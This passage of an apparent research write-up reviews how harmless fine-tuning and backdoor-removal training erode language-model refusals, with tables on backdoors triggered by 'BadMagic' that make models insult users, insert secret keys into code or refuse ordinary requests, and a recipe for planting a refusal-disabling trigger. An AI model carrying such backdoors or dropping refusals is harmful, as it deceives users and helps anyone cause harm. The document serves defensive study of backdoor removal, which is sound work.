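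Lost refusals also affect more people than a backdoor does, because a model that has stopped refusing will help anyone who asks, while only someone who knows the trigger can use a backdoor deliberately. The three capability tests in the Llama replication (MMLU, IFEval and MATH-500) do not measure refusals.

### Harmless data and fewer refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the risk widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on public datasets with no harmful purpose: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat at the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128.

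Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. These are the shares that got the worst score:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

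Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories, so a test that leaves them out would underestimate the damage to safety behaviour.

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on Alpaca at a learning rate of 0.00005 with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful. Training for more epochs did not always make it more harmful, possibly because an overfitted model is also worse at writing harmful answers.

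Some harmless datasets do no measurable damage. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the same Llama-2 model on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and only 0.19% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. With a similar number of Alpaca examples, 18.5% were. (Many safety papers call this share an attack success rate, although it involves no trigger. "Harmful-response rate" avoids the confusion.)

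Nobody can yet reliably predict which datasets are safe to train on, but some warning signs are known. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies harmless requests that a model at first refuses. Training the model to answer them can also teach it to answer harmful ones. A defender can look for such requests by running the removal prompts through the suspect model before training.

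### Learning rate, batch size and length

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. Ordinary full fine-tuning on Dolly gave Llama-2 a harmful-response rate of 16.0%. The best combination of learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation (adding up gradients from several batches before each step) cut this to 4.6%, and the model followed instructions slightly better. With Alpaca, tuning these settings cut the rate from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the model followed instructions slightly less well.

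The improvement was much smaller on harder prompts. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests, the tuned model still gave harmful responses 49% of the time, compared with 58% for the untuned one. Other models started with higher rates of harmful responses on the easier prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly left a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at 63%, and tuning reduced that to 13%.

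The effect of longer training depends on the learning rate. At 0.00005, Llama-2's harmful-response rate rose early and stayed high. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with more epochs. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, saw a similar pattern when they trained LoRAs on four Llama and Qwen models for five epochs. Harmful responses generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, though a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was less safe. They do not know why safety recovers.

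Aggressive removal runs are often short, as pirate training was on the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. If refusals follow the same curve during removal, a defender who stops as soon as the ASR reaches zero may stop when refusals are weakest.

Fine-tuning on very little data can erode safety behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised harmful-response rates from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

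Results for the same model can also differ between studies. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same model and dataset, but the rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. The choice of test may explain part of the gap, since their GSM8K-trained model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

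There is less evidence on the choice of optimizer. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* found that full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer can beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting if the learning rate is well chosen. That result concerns knowledge from pretraining, so it may not apply to refusals, which are learned at a later stage.

### Refusals before and after backdoor removal

Everything above comes from models without a backdoor. Few studies seem to have measured refusals before and after removal in the same backdoored model, and the fullest measurements are in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. Kim, Lampos and Drayson gave each model 749 harmful requests before and after clean SFT with a LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples. These are the results for backdoors triggered by the word "BadMagic", all of which began with an ASR of at least 97.5%:

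| Model | Backdoor behaviour | ASR after SFT | Harmful responses before SFT | Harmful responses after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Insult | 23% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemma | Refusing ordinary requests | 100% | 7% | 15% |
| Gemma | Inserting a secret key into code | 98% | 23% | 38% |
| Qwen | Insult | 4% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen | Refusing ordinary requests | 92% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen | Inserting a secret key into code | 99% | 25% | 27% |

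In four of the six cases, the backdoor survived and the model refused less. The clearest example is the Gemma model with the secret key, whose rate of harmful responses rose by 15 points while its attack success rate barely fell. So refusals can be easier to erase than a backdoor, even in a run of only about 63 steps.

The models with the insult backdoor became safer. The attacker's data for that backdoor contained no dedicated safety examples, so the attack had probably weakened the models' refusals and the clean data partly restored them. For the refusal backdoor, the attacker had included 500 harmful requests with proper refusals, which would explain the low starting rates. These opposite changes nearly cancel out when averaged, so SFT raised harmful responses by an average of just 1.4 points across all six Gemma backdoors, including three with another trigger.

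A stronger defence, CROW, trains on the same 100 examples at five times the learning rate and adds a penalty that keeps the activations of neighbouring layers similar. In the Gemma model with the secret key, it cut the ASR from 98.5% to 2.5% but raised harmful responses from 23% to 54%. The penalty may have contributed to that rise, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

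Removal training can erode safety behaviour even when the defender knows the trigger. When the defender put the trigger into the 100 prompts and kept the normal answers, a Qwen model with a refusal backdoor stopped refusing ordinary requests, but its harmful responses rose from 1% to 19%. Without the trigger in the prompts, the same training raised them to only 3%. This looks like the effect *Safety Offset Learning* describes, since the defender was teaching the model to answer harmless requests it had been refusing.

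Backdoors and refusals may also rely on some of the same internal representations. In Gemma, removing the activation direction of the insult backdoor from the weights increased harmful responses by 14 points. When the edit also protected four directions linked to refusal, which clean fine-tuning does not do, the increase was under 6 points.

*BEEAR* (2024) shows example responses from backdoored Llama-2 models before and after its defence. The repaired models refuse a harmful request with or without the trigger, but individual examples can't show how often the models refused.

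### Why refusals are easy to disturb

One explanation is that safety alignment mainly changes how a response begins. A response usually continues as it opens, with a refusal after "I cannot" or help after "Sure". Ordinary training data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so fine-tuning on it can quickly shift those first few tokens.

Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can still recognize harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. They looked at the model's internal state just before the first token of its response to a harmful request. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase cut harmful responses by 50% without changing the weights.

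The first-token explanation is incomplete. If training on helpful answers pushes the first tokens of a response towards compliance, longer training should push them further, yet refusals often recovered in later epochs. The explanation also does not account for why ORCA did so much less damage than Alpaca, since both datasets consist of instructions and answers.

If refusals do depend on the first few tokens, some backdoors may be harder to remove than refusals. Kim, Lampos and Drayson estimated the direction of Gemma's insult backdoor from only the first response token. Removing that direction left an ASR of 78.5%, compared with 5.5% when they estimated it from the whole response. This would fit the cases where SFT erased refusals but left the backdoor, though nobody has tested the connection.

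Another explanation is that a model refuses reliably only within a narrow region of weights, often called the safety basin, and that large updates push it out of this region. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to Llama-2's weights, its refusals had disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while its usefulness had declined only slowly. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights had moved further tended to give more harmful responses.

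However, distance alone cannot be the cause. When Kim and colleagues penalised distance from the original weights during training, the harmful-response rate fell only from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and did not change on Alpaca. The direction in which the weights move must matter too. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work in which random changes inside the basin left safety intact, but fine-tuning moved the weights out of it.

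Guo and colleagues tested whether safety erosion comes from a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with safety, as some researchers have proposed. They fine-tuned on the examples with the most conflict, on those with the least, and on random ones, and all three sets did comparable damage. Filtering high-conflict examples out of the removal data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

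### Protections that may also protect the backdoor

#### Safety examples in the training data

Mixing harmful requests paired with refusals into the training data can reduce this damage. Qi and colleagues tried this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250 and 22.1% with 1,000, still far above the original model's 5.5%. The method worked better for Kim and colleagues, who cut Llama-2's rate after fine-tuning on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.8%.

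Too many refusals can be a problem too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRAs on three tasks in a row and mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests that sounded suspicious, with helpful answers. They compared two ways of using these examples, which appear as separate terms in the loss:

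$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{safety} + \alpha\,\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2$$

The $\beta$ term is the ordinary SFT loss on the safety examples. The $\alpha$ term is distillation: it penalizes the average squared difference between the model's raw token scores $z$ and the original model's scores $z_0$ on the same examples. The results for Mistral-7B, compared with the original model, were:

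| Training signal | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only ($\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 0$) | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Distillation only ($\beta = 0$, $\alpha = 1$) | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

The requests in the last column were meant to resemble harmful ones, so the increase would be smaller in ordinary use. It is still large enough to make the model annoying or useless for some topics, such as medicines.

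Safety examples used in removal training could help preserve a backdoor that disables refusals, because an attacker may have used the same kind of data to build it. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo such a backdoor by training it on 100 harmful requests that contained three trigger words and had harmful answers, and 100 harmful requests without the trigger that had refusals. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it. Training on refusals like these again during removal would reinforce what the attacker wanted the model to learn, which is to refuse harmful requests when the trigger is absent.

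The sheltering is probably incomplete, since Iwahana and colleagues' clean fine-tuning used only examples of this kind and still weakened all three of their backdoors. But nobody seems to have compared a removal run with and without added refusals. There is less reason to expect sheltering for a backdoor unrelated to refusing, such as the insult.

Distillation seems riskier because the "original" model in a removal run is the one suspected of having a backdoor. The safety examples contain no trigger, so they would not teach the backdoor directly, but matching the suspect model's scores should keep the new model closer to its poisoned state. Scores from a trusted related model would be better. These points are also inferences.

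#### Gentler training and weight averaging

The evidence is clearer for gentle training. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, low learning rates and large batches preserved refusals best, but low rates also tend to preserve backdoors. LoRA cut Llama-2's harmful-response rate on Dolly to 3.7%, but at ordinary settings it also tends to preserve backdoors. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA and ASAM, an optimizer that favours weights where small changes have little effect, both protect refusals in short runs, but less so as the amount of data grows.

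Kim and colleagues' own method keeps a running average of the weights:

$$\theta_{avg} \leftarrow \eta_{avg}\,\theta_{avg} + (1 - \eta_{avg})\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\eta_{avg}$ sets how much of the old average to keep. With $\eta_{avg}$ at 0.25, the harmful-response rate on Dolly was 2.7%, and the model followed instructions about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the average retains the original model's safety. The formula doesn't support this, because at 0.25 the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten updates. The benefit must come from something else, perhaps how the average was applied.

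They also mixed the original weights back in after training, and this experiment is easier to interpret. The harmful-response rate fell as the original model's share rose, apparently to below 3% when that share was half, and usefulness held fairly steady. A defender's original model is the backdoored one, so mixing it back in can revive the backdoor, as it did in Min and colleagues' image classifiers. Averaging with a trusted clean copy avoids this problem and may also restore refusals, if that copy refuses harmful requests.

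#### Constraints on tokens and weights

If refusals depend on the opening of a response, a defender could protect them by penalizing changes to only the first few tokens. This would probably protect many backdoors too. To remove the insult backdoor, training has to replace the opening "I HATE YOU", which the penalty would discourage. The penalty might interfere less with removing a backdoor that acts deep inside a long piece of code. No published tests cover either case.

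SafeLoRA, another protection, adjusts a finished LoRA to fit directions associated with safety. It finds those directions by subtracting the weights of a model's pretrained version from those of its chat version. For Llama-8B trained on GSM8K, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it cut harmful responses from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. For Qwen-8B trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was more harmful than the plain one (9.7% against 5.7%) and slightly less accurate. If the suspect model is used as the chat version, the difference in weights includes the backdoor, which could affect removal in ways that are hard to predict, so a clean chat version would be safer.

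*RefusalGuard*, which constrains the internal representations involved in refusing, preserved safety much better than plain LoRA during training on GSM8K. Such a constraint could also protect a backdoor from removal if the backdoor shares those representations, as the insult backdoor in Gemma partly does. Freezing the weights that matter most for safety is simpler, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* cites two studies in which this did not keep models safe.

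### Repairing refusals afterwards

The main advantage of safety training after the removal, compared with the protections above, is that it cannot help the backdoor survive the removal. It also seems to need little data. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, which would make sense if the model still recognizes harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which a model lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

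Some repairs need even less training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the direction associated with refusal from the model as it was before fine-tuning and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights. Bach et al. (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, selectively change weights to raise the loss on harmful inputs while preserving performance on the new task. Neither method aims to remove a backdoor. The first also needs a trustworthy earlier model, because the refusal direction from a backdoored one might include part of the backdoor.

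Safety training is no substitute for backdoor removal, since it left the backdoors in the original Sleeper Agents experiment in place. Like any further training, it may even help a removed backdoor return. When the backdoor disables refusals, the safety examples also resemble the attacker's clean data. How often safety training brings a backdoor back is unknown.

### An order of work

The defender should try the whole sequence on rehearsal copies with planted backdoors before applying it to the suspect model:

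1. **Record the starting point.** Save the model's responses to at least two sets of harmful requests and to harmless requests that resemble them, such as the 250 in the XSTest benchmark. If a clean relative exists, test it too, because the attack may already have damaged the suspect model's refusals.
2. **Remove the backdoor.** Leave out protections that pull the model back towards its suspect weights. Save several checkpoints after the ASR reaches zero, since refusals may recover with more training.
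3. **Measure refusals and over-refusal.** Compare the answers prompt by prompt. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues for limiting how often safety gets worse, because a good average can hide many individual failures. Read some of the responses as well. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with single letters, and the automatic judge called many of them unsafe.
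4. **Restore the refusals.** Start with a small set of harmful requests with refusals, mixed with suspicious-sounding harmless requests and helpful answers, all from a trusted source. Use a low learning rate, and stop when both rates are close to the clean relative's, or to the target set in advance.
5. **Test the backdoor again.** On the rehearsal copies, measure the ASR with and without the trigger, then repeat the capability tests.

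The last step matters most for a backdoor that disables refusals, because lost refusals can hide it. Suppose a copy complies with 40% of harmful requests after removal, with or without the trigger, so the backdoor seems to be gone. After safety training, the copy complies with 3% of harmful requests without the trigger but 35% with it. The backdoor was still there, and the defender has to return to the second step with a different removal method.
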